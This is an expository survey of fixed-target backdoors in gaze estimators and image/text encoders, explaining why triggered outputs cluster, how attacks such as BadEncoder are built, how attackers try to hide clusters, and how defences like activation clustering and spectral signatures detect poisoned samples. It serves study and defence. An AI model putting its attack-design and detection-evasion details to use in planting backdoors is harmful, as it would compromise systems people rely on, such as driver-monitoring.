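# Fixed-target backdoors in models with continuous outputs: why they form clusters, and how attackers try to hide them

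## What is a fixed-target backdoor, and what changes when outputs are continuous?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The model works as its users expect on every other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Many people rent a cloud service to train their models or start with a network that someone else has trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a malicious trainer could return a network that did very well on the user's own validation samples and badly on inputs the attacker chose. Its first example was a classifier for handwritten digits.

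A fixed-target backdoor is meant to make the model produce the same output, which the attacker picks in advance, for every input with the trigger. In some other backdoors, the wrong output depends on the input. *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models* (Gulyás, 2025) describes an example from the BadNets experiments, in which the attack made the model read each digit as the next one up.

A gaze estimator, the running example here, takes a photograph of a face and returns the direction the person is looking as two angles, yaw (left or right) and pitch (up or down). Systems that monitor drivers' attention rely on such models. *SecureGaze* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoored estimator whose trigger was a piece of white tape on the face and whose target was (0°, 0°), roughly straight ahead. With the tape on, the model's outputs were on average between 0.98° and 1.71° from that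 target. With the tape off, the average was between 9.77° and 18.9°, as one would expect from people looking around. A driver wearing the tape could therefore stare at a phone and be recorded as looking straight ahead.

The formal definition comes from an earlier paper by much the same team, Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks*:

f(x) = y,  f(A(x)) = y_T

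Here f is the backdoored model, x is a clean input, y is the correct answer for x, A is the function that adds the trigger, and y_T is the attacker's target. The first equation hides the backdoor by requiring correct answers on clean inputs, and the second describes the attack. Because y_T does not depend on x, the model should give the same answer to any triggered photograph, whoever is in it and wherever they are looking. Some attacks put the same patch on every image, while others warp the image or generate a new pattern for each one, but each attack keeps its target fixed.

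Both equations are idealized. Du and colleagues note that a model can't be trained to output the target vector exactly, and when they need the "real" target, they use the mean of the triggered outputs. Clean outputs are approximate too. On clean inputs, the average error was 2.35° for their clean gaze model and 1.82° to 2.61° for four backdoored versions, so a user who checked accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

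### A list of labels against a continuum

A classifier has a short list of possible answers. One common traffic-sign dataset has 43 categories, and a defender who distrusts a model trained on it can check each category for a small input change that would push every image into it. Most methods for testing a suspect classifier do some version of this. A gaze estimator has no such list because its output varies continuously. A defender could divide the two gaze angles into a grid and check each cell, which would be tedious but possible. For a model that returns hundreds of numbers at once, any grid fine enough to be useful would have too many cells to search.

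The second difference matters more for what follows. A classifier computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the largest score, an operation written as arg max. Suppose that one triggered photograph gets scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, with the attacker's label first, and another gets 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The scores are very different, but the model returns the same label for both. The formula in *DeBackdoor* (2025), a work on detecting backdoors with little data, subtracts the largest score of any other label from the target's score. The attack succeeds on an input whenever the difference is above zero, so the differences of 0.97 and 0.05 for these two photographs count equally.

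A regression model (one that predicts continuous values) has no such final step. Du and colleagues (2024) write each component of the output as a weighted sum of the features in the layer before it:

y_j = w_j · h + b_j

where h is the vector of features, w_j a vector of weights and b_j a constant; some models apply one more smooth function afterwards. In a backdoored classifier, a few neurons can lift the target label above the rest, and arg max then throws away whatever the other neurons were doing. In a regression model every neuron contributes to the answer. If the lighting, the face or the true direction of gaze still influences the features, the influence shows up in the output unless the weights happen to cancel it. To satisfy f(A(x)) = y_T, training has to get rid of nearly all of that variation.

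Sameness also means something different in the two settings. A thousand photographs that all come back as "stop sign" are nothing odd, because a thousand honest photographs of stop signs do the same. A thousand gaze readings within a degree or two of one another, from people who were looking in all directions, are very odd indeed. (A defender who can read a classifier's scores, and not only its label, gets some of this information back.)

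### Counting hits and measuring misses

Researchers judge a backdoor in a classifier by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model returns the attacker's target label. Each output either matches that label or doesn't, so they can calculate the rate by counting matches.

With continuous outputs, almost no answer matches the target exactly, so a count of exact matches would be close to zero even for an excellent attack. One solution is to count the outputs that fall within a range around the target. Gulyás did this for head-pose estimation, where the model returns three angles, and called an attack successful when all three were within 10° of zero, meaning that the head faced forward. But the success rate then depends on the chosen range. Widening it to 15° can only raise the rate, though the model has not changed. Some outputs would also fall within the range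 without the trigger, because many people face forward anyway. Gulyás therefore added a stricter measure that considers only images for which the model's output was outside the range before the trigger was added.

*Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (Li, Kesidis and colleagues, 2021) also used a range to define success, in an early attack on a network that prices financial options. The trigger was a particular set of market conditions, and the attack succeeded if the network's price was between 1.4 and 1.6 times the true one. Depending on the set-up, 85% to 98% of triggered inputs produced a price in that range, against 0.4% for a network without the backdoor. The attacker's target moved with the true price, so the triggered outputs had no common point to cluster around, and the target was not fixed in the sense used here.

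Attack error avoids the arbitrary line. It is the average distance between the triggered outputs and the target:

attack error = (1/N) Σ d(f(A(x_i)), y_T)

with N triggered inputs and d whatever distance suits the task, which for gaze is the angle between two directions. A low value means a good attack. The figures for the tape earlier in this section were attack errors. In the 2024 experiments the four attacks had attack errors of 0.72° to 3.25°, close to the errors those same models made on clean images. The backdoor, in other words, hit its target about as precisely as the model did its normal job. Measured against where people were really looking, the triggered outputs were 14° to 16° off.

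A low attack error means that the triggered outputs are close together. Two outputs at distances a and b from the target are at most a + b apart, so the average distance between pairs of triggered outputs is at most twice the attack error, or about 3.4° for the gaze estimator with the tape. But outputs can be tightly clustered even when the attack error is high, if the cluster is away from the target. A success rate with a 10° range is weaker evidence of clustering than attack error, since the outputs could be anywhere within that range.

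### Encoders, and an attack on them

An encoder is a model that turns an image or a text into a vector, called an embedding, which other people use as input to their own models. An embedding contains hundreds of numbers or more, compared with two for a gaze direction. Someone who wants to recognise traffic signs can train a small classifier on embeddings from a ready-made image encoder, using far fewer labelled photographs than they would otherwise need. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, is a well-known example of an encoder.

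What matters in an embedding is mostly its direction. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. Encoder training often uses this measure directly. A common method makes two altered copies of a photograph, for instance by cropping and blurring, and trains the encoder to give the copies similar embeddings and different photographs dissimilar ones. CLIP applies the same idea to images and their captions, so it can be used to classify images without further training. The user writes a short sentence for each category, embeds the sentences, and picks the category whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image.

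*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) is the standard fixed-target attack on encoders. The attacker does not know what classifiers people will build later and cannot interfere with their training, so the target is a location in the embedding space. The attacker finds one or a few reference images of the desired category, such as a photograph of a truck, and alters the encoder so that any image with the trigger gets an embedding close to the truck's. A classifier that correctly classifies the truck photograph will then probably label the triggered image as a truck too.

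The objective has three parts. Write f for the original encoder, f′ for the backdoored one, r for a reference image and s for cosine similarity. Training tries to make all of these large on average:

- s(f′(A(x)), f′(r)), which draws triggered images towards the reference;
- s(f′(r), f(r)), which keeps the reference where the original encoder had put it;
- s(f′(x), f(x)), which keeps clean images where they were.

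With only the first term, the encoder could move the reference truck's embedding towards those of the triggered images, into a region that no classifier associates with trucks. The second term keeps the truck's embedding in place. When Jia and colleagues removed the terms one at a time, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 59% without the second term and to 9.5% without the first, which is about what a clean encoder gives by chance. Removing the third term harmed the attack as much as removing the first, because the classifier no longer recognised the reference truck. It also reduced accuracy on clean images from 76% to 50%.

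In the main experiments, which used two encoders and several image datasets, the attack's success rate ranged from 95% to 99.7%, and accuracy on clean images usually changed by no more than about one percentage point. The success rate against CLIP was above 99%.

These rates measure the output of the classifier at the end of the chain, so an attack can have a low success rate and still leave a dense cluster in the encoder's output. In one test, Jia and colleagues tried three different photographs of trucks as the single reference. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with the first, 11.6% with the second and 0.2% with the third. The last two rates were low because the classifier misclassified those photographs themselves. The embeddings of the triggered images presumably still clustered around those of the reference photographs, but in a region that the classifier gave the wrong label.

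### Who plants the backdoor

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Capability matters most for hiding a cluster, and it divides attackers into two kinds.

One kind of attacker controls only some of the training data. This attacker can add the trigger to some samples, and perhaps change their labels, but somebody else trains the model in the normal way. Gulyás assumes this kind of attacker, with no access to the model's weights or to the loss function (the quantity that training minimises). The other kind controls the training itself. Jia and colleagues consider a dishonest provider of encoders, or a third party who downloads a good encoder, tampers with it and republishes it. Of the four attacks that Du and colleagues tried on gaze estimators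 in 2024, two worked with standard training and two needed a modified procedure.

An attacker who controls training can add a term to the objective that influences how the outputs are distributed, such as a penalty when triggered outputs cluster together. An attacker who controls only the data can choose examples and labels but cannot control how the model fits them. The first attacker should therefore be better able to hide a cluster, and evidence from one setting does not carry over to the other.

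Both kinds differ from attacks meant to make the model less accurate overall. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies such attacks, in which the attacker slips bad points into the training data. These attacks have no trigger and no fixed target, so there is no separate group of triggered outputs to look for.

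### Where a defender can look

The first evidence of a fixed target may appear in the training data. In two of the three attack types that Gulyás tested, the poisoned images all had the label (0, 0, 0). Real head poses vary continuously, so many different faces with exactly the same three angles should raise suspicion. The third type avoided this clue by changing no labels and putting the trigger only on people who already faced forward.

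Signs of a backdoor can also be sought in a model's hidden features. Du and colleagues (2024) split a regression model into a part that turns the image into features and a short final part that turns the features into the answer, and they look for signs of a backdoor in both. The remaining place to look is the final outputs, the only place open to someone who can run a model but not inspect it. For encoders, hidden features and final outputs overlap, because an embedding is the encoder's final output and also a hidden feature of any classifier built on top of it.

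A defender's choice among these depends on what they have access to. Someone who collected the training data can screen it before training, but someone who downloaded a finished model usually has no poisoned data to screen. Checking each input as it arrives is possible, but it takes extra time for every image, which Du and colleagues consider a poor fit for gaze estimation because it needs quick answers. Their defender has only the model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, and must use these to find out whether a trigger exists.

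## Why does a fixed target pull outputs into a cluster?

Outputs that lie near one point also lie near one another. The previous section used this to put a rough limit on how far apart the gaze estimator's triggered outputs could be. Squaring the errors gives an exact relation between how precisely an attack hits its target and how much its outputs can vary.

### Splitting the error in two

Write z_i for the triggered output f(A(x_i)) and z̄ for the average of all N triggered outputs. Then

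(1/N) Σ ‖z_i − y_T‖² = ‖z̄ − y_T‖² + (1/N) Σ ‖z_i − z̄‖²

The left side is the mean squared attack error. The first term on the right is the squared distance between the average output and the target, and the second is the total variance of the outputs, which is the sum of the variances of their components. The equation follows from writing each error z_i − y_T as (z_i − z̄) + (z̄ − y_T) and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because it contains the sum of the deviations z_i − z̄, which is always zero.

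Neither term on the right can be negative, so the total variance can't be larger than the mean squared error. Suppose a backdoored gaze estimator has a root-mean-square attack error of 1°, and its clean outputs have a root-mean-square distance of 10° from their average. Angles this small behave almost like coordinates on a flat sheet, so the clean outputs have a total variance of about 100 square degrees, and the triggered outputs have at most about 1. The mean squared distance between two random outputs is twice the total variance, so the root-mean-square distance is about 14° between clean outputs and at most about 1.4° between triggered ones.

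The white-tape experiment followed this pattern. Du and colleagues asked four people to watch a red square that appeared in each corner of a 24-inch monitor in turn. Without the tape, the model's readings fell into four groups, one for each corner. With the tape, they all gathered tightly around (0°, 0°), even though the people were still following the square. The attack errors reported for this test are plain averages, so under the equation an average error of 1° does not guarantee a spread of at most 1°. The root-mean-square error is never smaller than the plain average, and a few readings that are far off could make it larger. However, the plotted readings show a tight group.

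The derivation applies to any model that brings its triggered outputs close to a fixed point, regardless of what the trigger looks like, what kind of network the model is or how the attacker trained it.

### The same argument for embeddings

Embeddings need a slightly different version, because what matters is their direction. Scale every triggered embedding to length 1 and call the results u_i. Let t be the target direction, also of length 1, and let m be the average cosine similarity between the triggered embeddings and t. For vectors of length 1 the cosine similarity is just the dot product, so if ū is the average of the u_i,

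m = ū · t

(1/N²) Σ Σ u_i · u_j = ū · ū = ‖ū‖²

The second line is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. Because t has length 1, ū · t can't be larger than ‖ū‖. As long as m is positive, it follows that

average pairwise similarity ≥ m²

An attack that reaches m = 0.995 therefore has an average pairwise similarity of at least 0.99. This average includes each embedding paired with itself, which always gives 1, but with a thousand embeddings these self-pairs raise the average by only about 0.00001. A cosine of 0.995 corresponds to an angle of 5.7°, and a cosine of 0.99 to 8.1°, which is larger by a factor of about √2, as it was for the gaze readings.

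The lower limit on similarity falls quickly as the attack gets less precise. For m = 0.9 the pairwise similarity must be at least 0.81, for m = 0.7 at least 0.49, and for m = 0.5 only 0.25. Similarity equals this minimum when the embeddings deviate from the target in directions that cancel out on average, and is higher when they share some of that deviation.

The calculation also works when the target is unknown. If we take t to be the direction of ū, m equals ‖ū‖ exactly. A measured pairwise similarity of 0.99 therefore means that the embeddings have an average cosine of 0.995 with their mean direction.

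### Close together, or far from everything else

Concentration is how close the triggered outputs are to one another, while displacement is how far they are, as a group, from the clean outputs. The two are easy to confuse, but a few made-up yaw readings show the difference.

| | Yaw readings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −15°, −5°, 5°, 15° | 0° | 11.2° |
| Concentrated but not displaced | −1°, 0°, 0°, 1° | 0° | 0.7° |
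| Displaced but not concentrated | 25°, 35°, 45°, 55° | 40° | 11.2° |

A precise attack would produce the concentrated readings if its target were the average clean gaze. The displaced readings are consistent with a backdoor that adds 40° to everyone's yaw. No fixed target could explain them, because their root-mean-square distance from any single value is at least 11.2°. A precise attack on a fixed target therefore has to concentrate the outputs, but how far it displaces them depends on where the target is.

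Some measurements mix displacement with spread. A large Wasserstein distance, for example, can come from either or both. It is the average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into another, using the matching that makes this average smallest. For readings on a line, the version with squared distances is found by sorting both sets, pairing them in order, and taking the square root of the average squared gap. This distance is 40° between the clean readings and the displaced ones. Between the clean readings and the concentrated ones it is still 10.5°, even though their averages are identical, because the outer readings have to move inwards.

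### Measurements of a backdoored encoder

In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how similar the embeddings were in an encoder attacked with BadEncoder. The average pairwise cosine similarity was 0.99 for triggered images and 0.27 for clean ones. For vectors of length 1, the total variance is 1 minus the average pairwise similarity, so it was about 0.01 for the triggered embeddings and 0.73 for the clean ones, a ratio of very roughly 1 to 70.

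The Wasserstein distance between triggered and clean embeddings was 0.1073, about 14 times the 0.0075 that chance alone produced between two random samples from the same clean images. In a two-dimensional plot, the triggered embeddings formed a small clump well outside the clean cloud, so much of this distance came from a shift in their position.

The same tests covered nine combinations of encoder and classification task. In the six that used encoders trained on smaller datasets, the pairwise similarity of triggered images was 0.99. In the other three, which used a larger encoder trained on ImageNet (over a million photographs), it was 0.93, 0.87 and 0.91. Clean images had values between 0.25 and 0.42 in all nine. The attack with a similarity of 0.87 still had a success rate of 99%, so an attack can work almost perfectly without clustering its outputs as tightly as BadEncoder usually does.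 By the inequality above, the average cosine between that attack's embeddings and any single direction was at most about 0.93.

The large distance between the triggered and clean embeddings is harder to explain. The attacker's target is the embedding of an ordinary truck or traffic sign, and nothing in BadEncoder's objective rewards distance from clean images. One likely reason is that the objective uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. Tao and colleagues found that a few of the 512 numbers in each triggered embedding were above 1, while almost all the numbers in clean embeddings were below 1. When they made the lengths of triggered and clean embeddings similar, the distance between the groups fell from 12.95 to 5.43 standard deviations of the clean embeddings in one setting, so length seems to account for much of the distance but not all of it.

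*IPBA* (2025), a paper on encoders that several parties train jointly without pooling their data, also describes displacement. In its plots for BadEncoder and for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, the features of triggered images lie far from those of clean images.

Displacement can shrink a great deal while concentration stays the same. Tao and colleagues also tested WB, an attack that other researchers designed to bring the features of triggered images closer to those of clean images. Averaged over the nine combinations, the relative distance was 2.17 clean standard deviations for WB and 12.27 for BadEncoder. The average pairwise similarity was 0.96 for both. Some of WB's remaining distance must come from the difference in spread, since a tight cluster can't match a widely spread set of features, wherever the cluster is centered.

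### Why more reference images don't spread the outputs

An attacker might hope to avoid a single cluster by using several reference images, such as three different trucks. In BadEncoder this doesn't help, and the reason is in the objective. Jia and colleagues average the similarity of every triggered image to every reference image. If r_1, …, r_k are the reference embeddings, scaled to length 1, and r̄ is their average, then a triggered embedding u contributes

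(1/k) Σ u · r_j = u · r̄

The right side no longer contains the separate references. Every triggered image scores best when its output points in the direction of r̄, so the three references act as one target.

Suppose three fixed references have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.4. The length of r̄ is then √0.6, or about 0.77, so no triggered embedding can have an average similarity above 0.77 with the references. Putting m = 0.77 into the inequality gives a minimum pairwise similarity of 0.6. But the objective is best satisfied when all the triggered embeddings point in the same direction, which gives them a pairwise similarity of 1.

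The references also move during training. The best possible score is the length of r̄, which grows as the references become more alike, so training can raise that limit by moving them together. Tao and colleagues describe the same process in steps. Training moves a triggered image towards one reference and later towards another, which indirectly draws the two references together. The objective's second term counteracts this by keeping each reference near its original embedding, but it doesn't directly stop the references from becoming similar.

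An experiment by Jia and colleagues with the three trucks fits this account. When they used all three photographs, 99.24% of the attacks succeeded. If the triggered images had split evenly among the three, and each photograph had kept the success rate it had when used alone, about 37% would have succeeded. The result is much easier to explain with one group of embeddings than with three, though the experiment didn't measure the cluster's shape.

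Moving triggered inputs to one place can also disturb clean inputs near it. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied a backdoored text encoder for the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose target was the style "black and white photo". A request without the trigger for a black and white photo of a cat produced a colour picture. They measured the change in a request's embedding as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clean and backdoored encoders' embeddings of it. Among requests without the trigger, those related to the target style changed 9.43 times as much on average as neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 for a blurred style and only 1.50 when the target was a dog.

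According to Chen and Zhu, this happens because training has to bring triggered requests to the target while keeping clean embeddings where they were. As a result, the target itself barely moves, but the region around it is distorted. Few ordinary requests are near the target, so an average over them hardly shows the distortion. The cluster can therefore affect clean outputs too, though the weak result for the dog suggests that the size of the effect depends a lot on the target.

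### Inside a regression model

So far the cluster has been in the model's final outputs. In a regression model it also shows up one layer earlier, in the features h from which the model computes its answer. Du and colleagues rewrite the weighted sum for each output component in terms of lengths and angles:

y_j = ‖w_j‖ ‖h‖ cos α_j + b_j

where α_j is the angle between the features and the weight vector w_j. The weights and the constant b_j are the same for every photograph, so any variation in y_j has to come from the length of h or from the angle.

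They then define two ratios. The ratio of angle variance (RAV) is the variance of α_j over triggered inputs divided by its variance over clean inputs, averaged over the output components. The ratio of norm variance (RNV) is the corresponding ratio for the length, or norm, ‖h‖. A ratio far below 1 means that the angle or norm varies much less over triggered inputs than over clean ones.

Du and colleagues measured both for four attacks on gaze and head-pose models. The attacks were WaNet; BadNets, which pastes the same patch on every image; Clean Label, which uses a patch only on images whose correct answer is already close to the target; and an input-aware attack, which generates a new pattern for each image.

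| Attack | Gaze: RAV | Gaze: RNV | Head pose: RAV | Head pose: RNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.043 | 1.45 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Input-aware | 0.049 | 2.57 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Clean Label | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.080 | 0.034 |
| WaNet | 0.031 | 0.85 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

The angle ratio is below 0.1 in all eight cases. The norm ratio is tiny for every head-pose model, but in two of the gaze models, feature length varies more with the trigger than without it.

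We can explain how the angles can be so steady while the lengths are not by splitting h into a part along w_j, of length c, and a part at right angles to it, of length q. Only c affects y_j, so a fixed target forces c to stay nearly constant, but q can still change.

If c is close to zero, the angle is close to 90° whatever q is. With c = 0.1, doubling q from 10 to 20 nearly doubles the length of h but moves the angle only from 89.4° to 89.7°. With c = 10, the same change in q moves the angle from 45° to 63°. In the gaze models with high norm ratios, Du and colleagues found that the triggered angles were almost exactly 90°. The output of those models is close to the constant b_j, and the length of the features hardly affects it.

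A constant output therefore doesn't logically require constant angles. When c is well away from zero, the angle and the length could both vary and still give the same output. Constant features are partly an empirical finding about these attacks. In the head-pose models, lengths and angles both became nearly constant, so the features seem to have lost more variation than a constant output required.

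Some experimental evidence suggests that steady angles make the attack more precise. Du and colleagues added a penalty to the WaNet attack that pushed the angle ratio towards 1, so that triggered angles would vary as much as clean ones. The average attack error over ten models rose from 1.51° to 5.71°. This increase would be expected when the angles are near 90°, where even a small change of angle has a large effect on the output. However, the experiment covered only one attack on one task, and a different way of spreading the features might increase the error less.

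*Assimilation Matters* (2025), a paper on models that combine vision and language, derives that the internal vectors for different tokens (the pieces into which a model divides its input) become more alike when the input has a trigger. That similarity is among the parts of a single input, whereas this section compares whole inputs with one another. A model could presumably have either effect without the other.

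### When the cluster is hard to see

An imprecise attack may not produce much of a cluster. If the gaze estimator's root-mean-square attack error were 8° and the clean spread 10°, the triggered outputs could have up to 64% of the clean variance. For an encoder whose clean images have a pairwise similarity of 0.27, the inequality no longer guarantees that triggered embeddings are more similar to each other than clean ones are once their average cosine with the target falls below about 0.52, because 0.52² is about 0.27. The triggered embeddings might still be tightly clustered.

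As the previous section explained, an attack with a low success rate can still produce a tight cluster. Tao and colleagues tested an attack by Carlini and Terzis on CLIP, and it succeeded on only 43.74% of triggered images. The triggered images still had an average pairwise similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.61 for clean images.

In the version of CLIP attacked with BadEncoder, the clean outputs were already crowded together. Clean images had a pairwise similarity of 0.72, and triggered images had one of 0.89. The variance of the triggered embeddings was about two fifths of the clean variance, compared with a seventieth in the encoder described earlier. Pairwise similarity should therefore be compared with the clean value for the same encoder, since 0.89 could be alarming in one encoder and only moderately high in another. The triggered embeddings were still displaced by 12.57 clean standard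 deviations, about as much as in the other encoders.

The reduction in variance also depends on the choice of clean inputs. Photographs of one driver on an empty motorway might have a gaze spread of only 3°. An attack with a root-mean-square error of 1° would then be guaranteed to reduce the variance only to a ninth of its clean value, whereas a more varied set of photographs would have shown a reduction to a hundredth.

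Finally, a cluster is only noticeable if it has enough members. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP models trained on data in which an attacker had altered as little as 0.01% of the samples. The altered samples had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones, which seems to contradict the clustering described above. This may be partly due to how sparseness is measured. A common measure is the distance from a sample to its k-th nearest neighbour. If fewer than k other altered samples are present, that neighbour has to be a clean one, however close together the altered samples are. With 0.01% of the data altered, a random batch of 10,000 samples would contain one altered sample on average, and it would look like an isolated point.

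## How do defenders pick out poisoned samples from the cluster?

Someone who collected the training data can search it for poisoned samples, which are the samples an attacker altered. These samples already contain the trigger, so a model's hidden features for them may form a cluster before the model is deployed. Researchers published the first methods for finding such clusters in 2018, for classifiers. A classifier outputs only a label, but its hidden features are vectors and can cluster as embeddings do.

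### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, which needs only the untrusted training set and its labels. The defender trains a network on the whole set and records the features in its last hidden layer for every sample. For each label, they then reduce each sample's features to about ten numbers and split the samples into two groups with k-means. This standard algorithm assigns each point to the nearer of two centers, moves the centers, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

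The method relies on the network giving clean and poisoned samples the same label for different reasons. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues put a post-it note on pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The network classified real speed-limit signs by their own features, but classified the altered pictures by the features of a stop sign together with the note.

K-means returns two groups even when nothing is wrong, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

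- Compare the sizes. Clean classes often split roughly in half, though the most uneven split was 30/70. A much smaller group is suspicious.
- Measure how well two groups fit the data, using the silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own group than to the other one. Clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned ones 0.09 to 0.33, so the ranges overlap slightly.
- Train a new network without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. Clean samples mostly get their given label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of whatever they really show.

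The third way worked best, but it requires training another network. Chen and colleagues divided the number of samples the new network classified under their given label by the number it classified under the most common other label. This ratio was at least 3.5 for every clean group and at most 0.13 for every poisoned one.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the two groups separated clean from poisoned handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy. On traffic signs and film reviews, the accuracy was 100%. The same procedure was only 58.6% accurate on the digits' raw pixels, so the separation came from what the network had learned.

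The digit experiment was easy in one respect, because the BadNets attack it used relabeled each poisoned digit as the next one. All the poisoned images under any one label therefore showed the same original digit, and some of their similarity may have come from the digit rather than the trigger. In a harder test, Chen and colleagues merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and the accuracy was still 99.9%.

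### The variance that a displaced group adds

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train a network on the untrusted data and examine the features one label at a time, but they score each sample instead of forming groups. The score is the sample's squared distance from the class average, measured along the direction in which the features of that class vary most. The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples. The method removes 1.5 times that many samples from each class, starting with the highest scores, and the defender then trains the network again.

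A short calculation shows why poisoned samples should stand out in that direction. Suppose a fraction e of a class is poisoned, and that along some line the clean samples average 0 and the poisoned ones average D. The average of the whole class is then eD. The clean group's average is eD away from it, and the poisoned group's average is (1 − e)D away. Together these gaps add

(1 − e)(eD)² + e((1 − e)D)² = e(1 − e)D²

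to the variance along the line. The ordinary variation within the two groups comes on top of this.

If we measure distances in standard deviations of the clean samples, the clean variance is 1. For e = 0.05, the factor e(1 − e) is 0.0475.

| Displacement D | Added variance | Total, if both groups have variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.75 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.19 |

With a displacement of 10, the samples vary almost six times as much along the poisoned direction as along an ordinary one. The center of the poisoned group is 9.5 from the class average and has a score of about 90, while clean samples average 1.25.

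With a displacement of 2, the extra variance can vanish in sampling noise. This isn't because 0.19 is too small to measure. In a class of 5,000 samples with bell-shaped features, the standard error of a variance of 1 is about 0.02, so someone who knew the right direction would see the increase easily. But the defender doesn't know the direction and has to search through all of them, and some directions have a high variance by luck. If there are 512 features and the true variance is 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory puts the highest variance in a sample of 5,000 at about

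(1 + √(512/5000))² ≈ 1.74

The search would therefore find a direction that has little to do with the backdoor. By the same theory, the top direction starts to point towards the poisoned group only when the added variance exceeds √(512/n), where n is the number of samples. An added variance of 0.19 exceeds this threshold only with more than 14,000 samples.

Even the right direction wouldn't separate the groups well. About 280 of the 4,750 clean samples would score higher than the center of the poisoned group, which has only 250 samples.

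Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates the two groups when D² is at least 6/e, in units where neither group has a variance above 1 in any direction. For e = 0.05, the displacement D must be at least about 11, so the example with 10 falls just short. However, the proof covers features of any shape, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant that would work.

The calculation also shows that the spectral test measures how far the poisoned cluster is from the clean average and hardly depends on how tight the cluster is. If all the poisoned samples were at a single point, the total variance in the table would fall by only 0.05. If that point were the clean average, the total would be 0.95, slightly less than for a clean class, and the poisoned samples would have some of the lowest scores, so the test would miss them.

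In experiments, the attacks displaced the features. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten categories, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one category. When they added poisoned images of cars to the cat category, the largest singular value of the features (a measure of spread along the main direction) rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

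In the main results, the test removed all 250 poisoned images for four of the eight attacks and left between 7 and 57 for the others. With 500 poisoned images, it never left more than 7. The attack with 57 left was also the weakest, with a success rate of 74%, so the network had probably not learned that trigger well enough for it to shift the images' features much. After retraining, the triggers worked about as rarely as they did on a network trained on clean data.

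### Clusters of any number and size

K-means with two clusters has trouble when one is much smaller than the other, and some clean classes naturally form several clusters. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) therefore infers the number of clusters from the data. To use this method, the defender needs the training set, access to the trained network's internals, and a small set of trusted clean samples from every class.

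Defenders first compress the features of each class to two dimensions and then apply DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions. It finds every point with at least a certain number of points (20 in these experiments, counting the point itself) within a fixed distance, joins overlapping neighbourhoods into clusters, and treats the remaining points as outliers. It can therefore find a small cluster beside a large one.

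The second step, centroid analysis, tests whether the cluster is poisoned or just a natural subgroup. The defender averages the cluster's original features and subtracts the average features of the trusted samples from the same class. They add this difference to the features of clean samples from all the other classes and let the rest of the network classify the result. If the cluster is poisoned, the difference should contain the trigger's features, and most of the samples will switch to the suspect class. The difference for a natural subgroup should have little effect.

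Guo and colleagues compared their method with several others, including Beatrix, which also needs a small set of clean samples. According to their description, Beatrix uses a Gram matrix, a table that shows how strongly each pair of features is active together. It learns the usual values for each class from the clean samples and gives an input a high score when its table is far from them. This can expose a sample whose features all look normal one by one. Two features might each be high in many clean images but almost never in the same one, and a trigger could activate both. (Beatrix's scores on BadEncoder, and on an attack called DRUPE that spreads the triggered embeddings out, come up with attackers who control training.)

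The table shows the AUC for handwritten digits with a small patch as the trigger. The AUC is roughly the probability that a random poisoned sample gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Poisoned share of the target class | Activation clustering | Beatrix | Density-based clustering with centroid analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.934 | 0.949 |
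| 5% | 0.628 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 55% | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Activation clustering is barely better than guessing when 2.5% of the class is poisoned. At 55%, its score is almost zero because it separates the clean and poisoned samples nearly perfectly but then flags the smaller group, which is now the clean one.

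Its AUC of 0.757 at 9.6% is much worse than the near-perfect result that Chen and colleagues got on the same digits at 10%. Guo and colleagues drew the poisoned images for each target from all the other digits, while Chen and colleagues drew them from just one, which probably made them easier to group.

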